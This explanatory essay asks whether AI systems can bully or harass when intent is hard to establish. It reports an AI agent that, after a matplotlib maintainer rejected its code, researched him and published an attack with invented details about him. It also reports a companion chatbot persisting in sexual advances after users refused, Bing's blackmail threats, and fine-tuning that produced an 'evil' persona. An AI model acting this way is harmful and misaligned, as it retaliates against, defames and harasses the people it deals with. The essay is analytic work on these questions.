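# Can intent-dependent wrongs such as bullying and harassment be attributed to AI systems?

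## What bullying and harassment are, and where intent comes in

Bullying and harassment are forms of mistreatment in which one party hurts, frightens or humiliates another, usually more than once. Researchers, schools and courts define them differently, but many definitions depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. Under these definitions, a bully must mean to hurt, so someone who does the same thing by accident is not a bully. That condition was easy to take for granted when humans wrote every insult. Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems now send people insults, threats and unwanted sexual messages, sometimes without a human choosing the words. Whether such a system can count as having bullied or harassed somebody depends first on what the two words require and which of several meanings of "intent" applies.

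### The classic definitions

Most researchers still start from the definition of bullying written by Dan Olweus, a Swedish-Norwegian psychologist who began studying aggression among schoolchildren in the 1970s. In *A Profile of Bullying at School* (ASCD, 2003), Olweus counted students as bullied when others expose them "repeatedly and over time, to negative actions". The definition requires intent, because a negative action is one in which someone "intentionally inflicts, or attempts to inflict, injury or discomfort". Such actions include blows, words, gestures, rumours and deliberate exclusion from a group. The victim must also be weaker, in the sense of having difficulty defending themselves.

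These criteria of intent, repetition and imbalance of power do not carry equal weight. Andrews, Cillessen and colleagues (2023) report in *Bullying and the Abuse of Power* that Olweus stressed power most and never thought repetition strictly necessary. He included repetition to screen out trivial incidents, and intent to screen out accidents, such as a child knocking another down in a game. Andrews and colleagues also note that intent is hard to measure, and researchers have increasingly studied bullies' goals instead. Dominance over others is a prominent one, and people can pursue a goal without being conscious of it. The shift to goals matters for machines because an observer can look for a goal in a pattern of behaviour without first settling what, if anything, the actor is aware of.

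Harassment in the ordinary sense requires less. Merriam-Webster defines the verb as "to annoy persistently", and also as creating a hostile situation for someone, especially through unwelcome words or conduct. Neither definition mentions an aim, and a person can persistently annoy someone without realising it. The U.S. Department of Education (2010) was more explicit in a letter to schools about civil rights law, explaining that harassment need not involve intent to harm, a specific target or repeated incidents. Harassment violates those laws when it is based on race, colour, national origin, sex or disability and is severe, pervasive or persistent enough to interfere with a student's education. Criminal statutes on stalking and threatening messages often don't require that the conduct be based on such a trait, and they differ in the state of mind they require of the sender.

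### The dispute over intent

The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who run the Cyberbullying Research Center in the United States, define cyberbullying as "willful and repeated harm" inflicted through computers, phones and other devices. Patchin defended the word "willful" in the center's *The Case for Including Intent in a Definition of Bullying* after three colleagues challenged it at a conference. Stan Davis held that a hurtful act is bullying if the person should have known it could hurt. Elizabeth Englander objected that an intent requirement makes teachers try to work out what students were thinking. Lori Ernsperger's objection concerned students with disabilities.

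Patchin mainly argues that without intent, the word "bullying" covers too much. People accidentally bump into each other in hallways, spill hot tea on a neighbour's lap and drive into stationary cars. All of these acts are unwelcome and some do harm, but nobody calls them bullying. Patchin thinks that using the word for every hurtful act dilutes a term that should be kept for something more serious, and that teachers can stop unintended harm without calling it bullying.

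The accidents count against "unwelcome conduct" as a definition on its own, but much less against a definition that has other conditions. Ernsperger's handbook, *Recognize, Respond, Report* (Brookes Publishing, 2021), lists the common defining terms as repeated actions, harm to the victim, unwelcome behaviour and a victim with less power. Intent is not on the list, but a single spilled cup of tea would still not qualify because it is not repeated.

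Ernsperger put a harder case to Patchin. A 16-year-old tennis player has diabetes and a genetic disorder, and for a year his teammates mock him for visiting the school nurse and needing snack breaks. He stops going to the nurse and eventually leaves the team. The school replies that the teammates were good kids who did not mean it. Ernsperger argues, partly on legal grounds, that a school whose bullying policy covers only "willful" conduct needs a second policy for students protected by civil rights law, because disability harassment depends on whether the conduct was unwelcome.

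Patchin agreed that staff should step in, but held that if the teammates truly did not realise they were doing harm, they were being mean and were not bullying. He would still call the behaviour intentional if a reasonable person would have known it was harmful, and he held that a student who carries on after someone has explained the harm has shown willfulness. Both tests require less than intent, although Patchin keeps the word. The first concerns what the student should have noticed, whatever his aim. The second establishes that he knew about the harm, but his aim may still have been to get a laugh.

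Other researchers have dropped intent from their definitions. *Measuring 8 to 12 year old children's self-report of power imbalance* mentions the same reasonable-person test but leaves out intent, in part because it is hard to observe. International bodies have also moved away from requiring intent. UNESCO's *Recommendations by the Scientific Committee on preventing and addressing school bullying* (2020) says that not all perpetrators act intentionally, since some are following group dynamics. UNESCO and the World Anti-Bullying Forum, an international conference of researchers and practitioners, then set up a working group to write a new definition, which appeared in the UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying's *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024).

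The new definition describes school bullying as "a damaging social process" marked by an imbalance of power that social and institutional norms drive. The process is often repeated and takes the form of "unwanted interpersonal behaviour among students or school personnel". It harms the targets and the whole school, and the harm may be physical, emotional or social. The definition does not mention intent. The older definition, which the working group printed for comparison, does not use the word either. It describes "unwanted aggressive behaviour" that is repeated and involves an imbalance of power. But psychologists generally build hostile intent into the idea of aggression, as Andrews and colleagues point out, so replacing "aggressive" with "interpersonal" removed the condition. The working group instead explained that a child who bullies often knows the behaviour does harm, and sometimes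 acts out of loyalty to a group.

Although the definition no longer requires a hostile mind, it still excludes chatbots because of the kind of actor they are. A chatbot is neither a student nor a member of staff, and "interpersonal" behaviour takes place between persons. The exclusion seems to be a by-product of the subject, since the working group was writing about schools and its explanation deals with belonging, hierarchy and contempt among people. A pupil who uses a chatbot to torment a classmate still falls within the definition.

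A third option is to keep intent in the definition of bullying and give unintentional harm a separate name. Badger's *Bullying or counter-connecting?* describes a University of Oxford team that consulted seven special-school teachers and seven parents of children with special educational needs. The team kept intentional harm as a condition of bullying and coined "counter-connecting" for repeated behaviour that victimises someone without any intention to harm. Badger gives the example of a child who wants a friend, does not know how to make one, and punches the other child day after day, believing that this forms a bond. In a university news item by Sherkunov, *New definition for bullying released to better support pupils and schools*, Badger says that there is a victim in such a case but no bully.

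Researchers still disagree about these positions. *How do we identify potential perpetrators of indirect bullying*, a review from January 2026, still names intentional aggression as an essential element. According to research surveyed in *Understanding and defining bullying*, children rarely mention intent, repetition or power when they define bullying, and girls more often mention the effect on the target. Yet some students in the focus groups for *Beyond the Surface* (2025) insisted that a bully acts deliberately. The choice of wording also affects the statistics. In *Bullying Trends or Definitional Drift?*, Brisson (2025) objected to a study of bullying over time because the survey's 2018 preamble mentioned the bully's intent to harm and its 1998 preamble did not. Anyone who argues that AI systems cannot bully because they cannot intend is therefore taking one side in an unresolved dispute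 about what counts as bullying among humans.

### The ladder of mental states

Patchin's concessions show that "intent" can mean many different things. Criminal lawyers call the state of mind that an offence requires its mental element, or *mens rea*. They distinguish several such states and rank them by how blameworthy each is. The best-known ranking is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962.

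Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to C. W., a Colorado musician he had never met. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), reproduced on FindLaw, she never answered and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. Some messages were banal. One read "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." C. W. stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The table keeps these messages and her fear the same and changes only the sender, who is imaginary from here on.

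| Mental state | Test in the Code | A sender of the same messages who meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the result is the actor's "conscious object" | He wants C. W. to be afraid, or wants her afraid so that she will give in and reply |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that the result is practically certain | He wants only her attention, but a friend of hers has told him that every message terrifies her, and he believes it |
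| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He suspects that she may well read the messages as threats, and sends them anyway |
| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk | He sincerely thinks the two of them are friends, though any reasonable person would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the blocked accounts |
| Strict liability | None | He wrote the lines as lyrics for a bandmate, and a fault at the site delivered them to C. W. |

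Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a sender who acts on purpose also meets a recklessness test. Strict liability, which the Code calls "absolute", requires no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. The Code limits it to minor offences and to other statutes where legislators plainly intended it.

The top two rows correspond to direct and oblique intent. Direct intent means acting in order to bring about an outcome, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Oblique intent means acting while knowing that the outcome is practically certain, but without aiming at it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the harm doesn't occur. If C. W. feels no fear, the sender who set out to frighten her has failed, but the one who craved her attention has lost nothing and may be relieved.

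Lawyers disagree about whether purpose and knowledge both count as "intent". The Code uses "intentionally" only for purpose, but it lets knowledge satisfy a requirement that someone act "wilfully", which is close to Hinduja and Patchin's word. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing separately in *Counterman*, described a tradition in which people intend both what they desire to cause and what they know is substantially certain to follow. Justice Elena Kagan, in the majority opinion excerpted in Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*, listed purpose and knowledge as separate levels but added that courts do not often distinguish them.

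Colorado's courts had convicted Counterman by asking whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, which is roughly the negligence level. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside and held that a prosecution for threats must prove at least recklessness, although C. W.'s fear was the same under either rule.

For an AI system, the important dividing line among these levels of fault is between recklessness and negligence. The Code defines purpose, knowledge and recklessness by the actor's awareness, using terms such as "conscious object", "aware" and "consciously" disregarding a risk. Negligence compares the actor with a reasonable person, so an actor can be negligent without noticing anything, and strict liability requires only the conduct. A prior obstacle is that the Code applies to a "person" or "actor", defined to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations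 and unincorporated associations, and the definition does not list software.

### Chatbots and AI agents

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large network of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights on huge quantities of text until the model is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. When a user writes something, the software feeds the model the conversation and standing instructions from the company that offers the service. The model returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the conversation, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Further training, with human ratings and automatic scoring, makes some kinds of reply more likely, such as polite ones, or affectionate ones in a companion chatbot, which companies sell as a friend or partner. No programmer writes or approves the particular sentence that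 reaches the user. This mechanism does not by itself show that the system has no goals, since training to predict text and to score well could produce stable patterns that function like goals.

An AI agent is the same kind of model connected to tools. Its output can be a command to search the web, send an email or publish a post. Software carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input text and runs the model again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The operator, whoever set up and runs the agent, may have given it only a broad task and may never read what it sends. An agent can write to strangers who never agreed to deal with it, whereas a chatbot's insult normally reaches someone who chose to open the conversation.

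### Three questions in one

The question "Did the AI harass her?" combines three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether someone was wronged. The second is whether the system did it with whatever purpose, knowledge or carelessness the definition in use requires. The third is who answers for it, whether by putting it right, paying compensation or being punished.

In human cases, whether someone was mistreated, whether it was bullying, and who has to respond are separate questions. Ernsperger and Patchin agree that the tennis player's teammates treated him badly, but disagree about whether they bullied him. In Badger's example, a lonely child hurts someone without being a bully, and the teachers still have to act. The U.S. Department of Education's letter made schools responsible for dealing with harassment that they knew about or reasonably should have known about, even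 though the harassers were pupils.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to promote a band, and the agent sends a rival singer a hundred contemptuous messages. The singer may have been wronged even if nothing in the agent counts as intent. Strong evidence that the agent had pursued her distress as a goal would support attributing the harassment to it, in the sense of treating the act and the aim as the agent's own. She would still need someone to compensate her. The operator, the deployer that offers the model as a service and the developer that trained it might each owe her compensation for their own carelessness, whether or not the agent was trying to distress her.

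## What AI systems have said and done to people

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a stranger who had turned down its work. Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Users download it about 130 million times a month, and he and other volunteers decide which proposed changes go into its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four blog posts about the affair, describes a surge of poor proposals from people using AI tools. The maintainers had responded by requiring that every contribution involve a human who understood the change.

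### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that gives an agent a written personality and lets it work unattended on its owner's computer. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, the agent took up a task labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). It proposed swapping one function for a faster one in three places, and reported that this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

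Shambaugh closed the proposal, saying the task was for human contributors. The maintainers set such tasks aside to teach newcomers, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular machine and dropped the idea.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Before writing it, the agent had searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and looked for personal information about him online. The post accused him of prejudice, and of hypocrisy because the project had accepted a 25% speed-up of his own. It presented invented details as fact. It also speculated about his motives, claiming that AI threatened him and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed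 proposal, addressing Shambaugh by username.

A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists the steps under the heading "Counterattack". The commands that retrieved Shambaugh's activity are labelled "Research the target". Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The planned next steps were to watch whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". Anyone would call these notes hostile if a human had written them, but it is harder to say whether they show that a language model intended harm.

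The agent later apologised on GitHub and in a post called "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". The blogger DeepakNess quotes its promise to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". The original attack stayed online, and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

The episode damaged Shambaugh's reputation more than it frightened him. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog without reading his account. The news site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the story because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. But in an interview a month later for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh said that he was "never fearful" and did not consider the post libellous. He had recognised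 the author as an agent, so he did not picture an unhinged person behind it. A target who knew less about agents could easily have been as frightened as C. W. was by Billy Counterman's messages.

### The operator and the personality file

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh published in his fourth post. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them, propose the changes and blog often about the work. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

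According to the operator, supervision consisted of messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator wrote "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

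OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which carries over from one session to the next. The operator's version opened by describing the agent as important and a "scientific programming God". The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions, support free speech, push back when necessary and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file also included some restraints, such as "Charm over cruelty".
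The section headed "The Only Real Rule" contained an instruction not to be an asshole or leak private information, and a statement that everything else was fair game.

The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and no jailbreak, which is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Shambaugh told Weiss that the attack was not far outside what he would expect from such a file. He argued that a model that predicts text takes on a coherent role, and that the internet has plenty of examples of proud, opinionated people lashing out.

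A human may not have chosen the combative lines. The file included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator could not say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added or changed. Some of the text has spelling mistakes typical of a human ("Your a scientific programming God!"), while other lines resemble AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely started the file and the agent added to it.

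### How likely it is that the agent acted alone

Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said there was no way to know whether a human was behind the incident. Shambaugh took the doubt seriously and estimated the odds of three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence Shambaugh cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
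| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The proposal, attack and apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. The research and two long posts came too fast for a person working by hand. The agent's prose has the habits of AI text, and the operator's statement does not. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not suit a troll. |
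| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, gave a half-hearted apology after six days and may have invented the personality file. Public logs cover only GitHub. Excitement about OpenClaw gave the operator a motive to pretend that the agent acted alone. |
| A human posed as an agent, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | This type of attack had not happened before. An early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. |

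The 59 hours come from GitHub's activity records. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is strong evidence against a human impostor, who would have needed to sleep. It is much weaker evidence against an operator giving orders, because one short message would have been enough. Shambaugh accepted in the interview with Weiss that someone could have steered the agent part of the time. Similarly, the writing style helps establish who composed the sentences, but a person could still have asked for them.

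Shambaugh's estimate of a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously and a 20% chance that its operator ordered the attack therefore rests largely on the operator's word and on circumstantial signs such as the apology. The agent commented that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gave the comment little weight. He took the attack staying online after the apology as a sign that nobody was supervising, but an operator who was enjoying the attention would also have left it up. His estimate is the considered judgment of someone close to the events, and autonomous action does look more likely than not, but a 20% chance that a person gave the order is still large.

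Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack makes little difference to the public, since targeted harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. But it matters a great deal for attribution. If the operator ordered the attack, a human chose the target and the purpose, and the agent was the means. If the operator's account is true, no human chose the target or the purpose, although the operator did let the agent reply to strangers without reading its replies first.

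### Complaints about Replika

One of the larger bodies of evidence on repeated conduct towards many users concerns Replika, a companion chatbot from Luka with more than 10 million registered users. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi of Drexel University collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the app from the US Google Play Store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and used software to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105.

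The researchers used a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to search the reviews for complaints of sexual harassment by the app. It flagged 1,040 reviews, and human checkers rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800 for the study. On a test set of 500 reviews, the model's labels had agreed well with those of two human readers. But the final check covered only the reviews the model had flagged, so the number of complaints it missed is unknown.

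The researchers then sorted the 800 by what had happened, and a review could fall under several headings:

| Type of complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent sexual behaviour despite the user's discomfort or objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic approaches followed by an offer to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
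| Failure of safety measures such as stop phrases, downvotes and relationship settings | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Many complaints describe a chatbot that continued after the user refused. One reviewer wrote, "It attempted to have sex with me after I said no several times" (the researchers altered the wording to protect the reviewer's privacy). Another user chose the "brother" setting to prevent advances but received them anyway. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors, including one who said they were in elementary school.

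The first figure is 22% of the reviews that were already about harassment, although Drexel University's news release about the study, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, describes it as 22% of users. Such complaints never exceeded 2.97% of a month's reviews. That share cannot be converted into a rate among users, because most users don't write reviews and angry users have more reason to. The reviews also don't include the conversations, so a reader cannot check what the chatbot sent or what the user had typed just before.

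The reviews support the claim that a substantial number of people, over several years, independently described similar conduct. The timing of the complaints also gives some reason to believe them. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars gained the ability to send selfies, and peaked that December, when its maker, Luka, extended erotic selfies to male avatars. They fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023, following action by Italy's data protection authority. Press coverage could have influenced what people wrote, but the pattern is what one would expect if the complaints reflected a real change in the product.

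The study could count these reviews as reports of harassment because its definition covers "unwanted or unwelcome sexual behavior" on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. The definition does not mention the sender's state of mind. Namvarpour and colleagues also state that AI-induced harassment differs from human harassment in intent, since it stems from biased algorithms, flawed training data and poor design. They may well be right, but their evidence is a collection of app reviews, which describe what users experienced and could not confirm or refute that claim.

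### Australian children and "AI bullying kids"

Politicians have used the word "bullying" less cautiously. In October 2025 Jason Clare, Australia's education minister, announced a national plan against school bullying. "It's not kids bullying kids, it's AI bullying kids," he told reporters, according to the Australian Department of Education's *Press conference*. He said chatbots were humiliating children, calling them losers and telling them to kill themselves. He repeated the claim on television the next day, according to the department's *Transcript*.

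Clare based this on a briefing that the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had given education ministers the day before, and on "stories overseas" of children who had killed themselves. SBS's *AI 'supercharging' bullying, minister warns* also cited a 2024 American lawsuit, testimony by bereaved parents at a US Senate hearing, and an ABC report in which a youth counsellor said that a chatbot had encouraged an Australian teenager to commit suicide. These are grave allegations about individual children, but they don't show how common such treatment is, and Clare gave no figure. He also said he was told in the briefing that most online bullying happens on TikTok and Snapchat.

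In August 2026, the regulator published *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), an online survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, conducted in February and early March of that year. A commercial panel recruited the children through their parents. The researchers used quotas and weighting so that the sample broadly matched the national population on traits such as age, sex and region, but it includes only families who sign up for surveys. The figures on harm cover the 1,539 children who had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or a companion such as Character.AI.

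One in five of these users (20%) reported at least one "potentially inappropriate or harmful" interaction. That figure covers a wide range of things:

- 13% reported controlling behaviour, most often that the AI tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop (8%), and sometimes that it claimed to be the only one who understood them (5%).
- 9% had seen it make mean, offensive or unfair remarks about a group of people.
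- 6% reported bullying or hateful treatment aimed at them personally.
- 6% reported harmful advice, such as a suggestion that it was okay to do something that might hurt them or someone else.
- 7% of the teenagers reported sexual chat, or nude or sexual images.

The relevant figure for Clare's statement is therefore 6%, or roughly 90 of the children surveyed. Even this is broader than bullying in Olweus's sense. It combines name-calling and mean remarks (4%), offensive remarks about the child's identity (3%) and requests to do something that made the child feel uncomfortable or unsafe (3%). The question was whether an AI had "ever" done these things, so a child could be counted after one rude reply. The survey also had no specific question about whether a chatbot had told the child to commit suicide.

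Clare was right that some children say AI systems have been cruel to them. But his replacement of "kids bullying kids" with "AI bullying kids" went well beyond the evidence, both in October 2025 and after the survey. His examples also mix insults, such as a chatbot calling a child a loser, with cases where a chatbot goes along with a child's suicidal thoughts. In those cases the chatbot may be warm and agreeable throughout, and could do far greater harm than an insult would.

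### Abuse the system starts and abuse a user directs

Herbert and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know whether the children in the survey had asked for the nude images and sexual conversations they reported. They point out that some teenagers may be using AI tools to explore their sexuality. Sexual messages to a child raise concerns whether or not the child requested them, but only unrequested messages look like harassment by the system, even though the wording can be identical in both cases.

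Abuse that an AI system starts differs from abuse that a user directs. Abuse is system-started when neither the recipient nor anyone else asked for the insult, threat or sexual advance. Replika users who wanted a friend and received lingerie pictures describe this kind of abuse, and the Shambaugh case is another example if the operator's account is true. Abuse is user-directed when a person picks the target or the content and uses the system to produce it. A journalist at Clare's press conference described students who had uploaded photographs of female classmates to an AI tool that removed their clothes, and then shared the results. The students supplied the intent in that case, so the harassment can be attributed to them without deciding whether an AI system has a mind.

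A user can both request abuse and receive it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a savage critique of their poetry has no grounds to complain about getting one. But a request can stop applying partway through a conversation. One Replika reviewer had paid for the "Romantic Partner" setting and still objected to what they called assaults in the role-play. Another said the chatbot kept sexualising them in role-play after they had said they were a minor. Even if the user started the scene in such cases, everything after the objection happened against their stated wishes. It is therefore better to judge each message by whether anyone's request still covers it than to classify the whole conversation by who began it.

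A company's own choices can also lie behind messages that seem to come from the chatbot. Several Replika users received an unrequested blurred sexual image followed by an invitation to subscribe, in one case by the seventh message of the first conversation. From the recipient's side, this counts as system-started. But a sales prompt attached to an image is a product feature, which suggests that people at Luka had a commercial purpose. The persistent advances may have a different origin. Afsaneh Razi, who co-wrote the study, suggested in the university's release that companies were probably training chatbots on their users' own conversations without screening out harmful ones. If so, the company was careless about what its chatbot learned, and nobody there need have wanted any particular user to receive an advance.

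## Whether a machine can have intentions

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot that she has failed her driving test, and it replies, "You're pathetic. No wonder nobody calls you." She did not ask for an insult, and nobody at the company wrote one. Whether the chatbot intended anything depends on what an intention is, which philosophers have long disagreed about, and on what the chatbot is said to have intended.

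### Act, effect and malice

Someone can intend to insult a person without intending to hurt them. At a comedy roast, guests insult the host on purpose and expect the host to laugh. A drill sergeant who calls a recruit useless wants the words to hurt, but only to make the recruit train harder. Malice goes further, because a malicious person wants the target to suffer for its own sake, so a malicious sergeant would keep insulting the recruit after the training was over.

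Both sergeants have direct intent, though one wants the recruit's distress as a means and the other as an end. Olweus's definition of bullying does not depend on why the bully intends the discomfort. A boy who frightens classmates to get their lunch money is a bully even if he doesn't care about their fear once he has the money. So an AI system would not need malice to bully someone in Olweus's sense, but it would need to aim at that person's distress.

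### Four accounts of intention

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason, such as "to teach her a lesson". Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm, working a pump and poisoning the people inside, all at once. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is working the pump intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally.

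The woman can ask the chatbot why it called her pathetic, and it will probably give a fluent answer, but that answer may be a guess from the conversation so far. Anscombe held that people, by contrast, know what they are doing without observing themselves. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, plays to the end, has it reveal the object and then regenerates that last reply. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have settled on one at the start. Similarly, if the chatbot explains the insult as a joke on one run and as tough love on the next, there is little basis for thinking that either explanation reports a reason it had at the time. For Anscombe, this would not quite settle whether the chatbot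 had an intention, because she thought that a cat stalking a bird has one although the cat cannot express it.

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, argued in 1963 that someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause the action. On this account, the chatbot intended to hurt the woman if something in it worked as a desire for her distress, something else worked as a belief that the insult would distress her, and the two together caused the reply. There is some evidence that language models have states that work like beliefs. In episode 26 of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which true and false statements put a language model into distinguishable internal states. By shifting those states, researchers could make the model respond as if Paris were not the capital of France.

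A desire for her distress is harder to establish, because other causes could produce the same words. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he accidentally loosens his grip. His desire causes the fall, but he does not drop the man intentionally. Similarly, a run of bitter dialogue could make a bitter reply more probable even if nothing in the model represents her distress as a goal.

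Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, took intentions to be commitments to plans. Someone who intends to do something treats the decision as settled, rules out options that conflict with it and works out the steps. This commitment also distinguishes what people intend from what they merely expect. If hurting the woman were part of a plan, the chatbot would look for another remark when the first one failed to upset her, but it would have no such reason to try again if her hurt were only an expected side effect.

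A single insult is therefore weak evidence of intention in Bratman's sense, and a long campaign by an AI agent is better evidence. *Agents and Philosophy* traces an older design for AI agents, with separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions, to Bratman's work. Current agents built on language models often write out a plan in bullet points and then follow it, as Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). MJ Rathbun's list of next steps against Scott Shambaugh looks like such a plan. The list was only text, but a plan that stays in an agent's input can constrain what the agent does next, as intentions do in Bratman's account.

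The American philosopher Daniel Dennett's account sets the fewest requirements for what is inside the system. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. People do this with a chess program when they expect it to protect its queen because it "wants" to win. For Dennett, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system really does have those beliefs and goals.

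Applying this to the insult means comparing what each explanation predicts. If the chatbot wants to hurt the woman, it should return to the subject when she changes it and try another way to hurt her when she laughs. If it is only continuing a bitter scene, it should soften when she does. An observer who saw only the one reply could not tell which explanation was right and would have no reason to prefer the hostile one.

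### Borrowed meaning

John Searle rejected this approach. In his 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and his written answers convince people outside that he understands the language. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. He also distinguished between original and derived intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. A shopping list has derived intentionality because it is about milk only if people write and read it that way, whereas the shopper's thought has original intentionality because it is about milk without anyone interpreting it. Searle held that computers have only derived intentionality.

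The chatbot's insult can still have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even a language model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from the human writing it learned from, although they think the idea faces problems elsewhere. "Pathetic" is an insult because of how English speakers use the word. But that explains only why the reply is insulting. None of the millions of people whose writing the model learned from aimed the insult at this woman. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the theory that a model's words have meaning because of the function they serve. Even if the theory is right, it leaves open whether the model does anything intentionally.

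If a user had asked for the insult, the chatbot's intention could derive from that user's, just as a threatening letter's derives from its author's. When the system starts the abuse, there may be no hostile human intention behind it. If there is none, Searle's view implies that the woman received a real insult that nobody intended.

Dennett replied to Searle that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection built human brains to keep track of food, danger and other people. Goldstein and Levinstein argue similarly that training a language model selects for internal states that track the world, because such states improve its predictions. The dispute is over whether selection is enough to produce states that are really about something, or whether something more is needed, such as consciousness, as Searle held, and experiments on chatbots could not settle this question by themselves.

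### Playing a hostile character

Another possibility is that the hostile aim belongs to a character and not to the system. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as playing roles it has learned from novels, screenplays, interviews and other text. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened them with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them. On the role-play view, the chatbot was continuing familiar stories about rejected lovers and rogue machines. Like an improvising performer, a chatbot starts with many possible characters and rules some out with each new line. In this account, the model has no goals of its own beneath the roles it plays.

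On this view, the woman's chatbot has started playing a cruel companion, and the character means to hurt her in the way that Iago means to ruin Othello. An actor playing Iago also has intentions of his own, and if he left the stage to abuse someone in the audience, that person could blame him for those intentions. Shanahan and colleagues find no such performer behind the chatbot's character, so the only hostile intention is fictional.

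But the woman is real, and Shanahan and colleagues accept that when role-play has real effects, through a user or tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look moot. They also limit their account to models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into products, and say it is unclear how well the account applies after that training.

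Later research suggests that some characters are more than passing roles. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as answering a coding question with a command that deletes files. The models became nasty on unrelated subjects too. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, one named Hitler. The change corresponds to a shift along one direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can bring out this "evil" persona by shifting the activations in that direction and suppress it by shifting them the opposite way.

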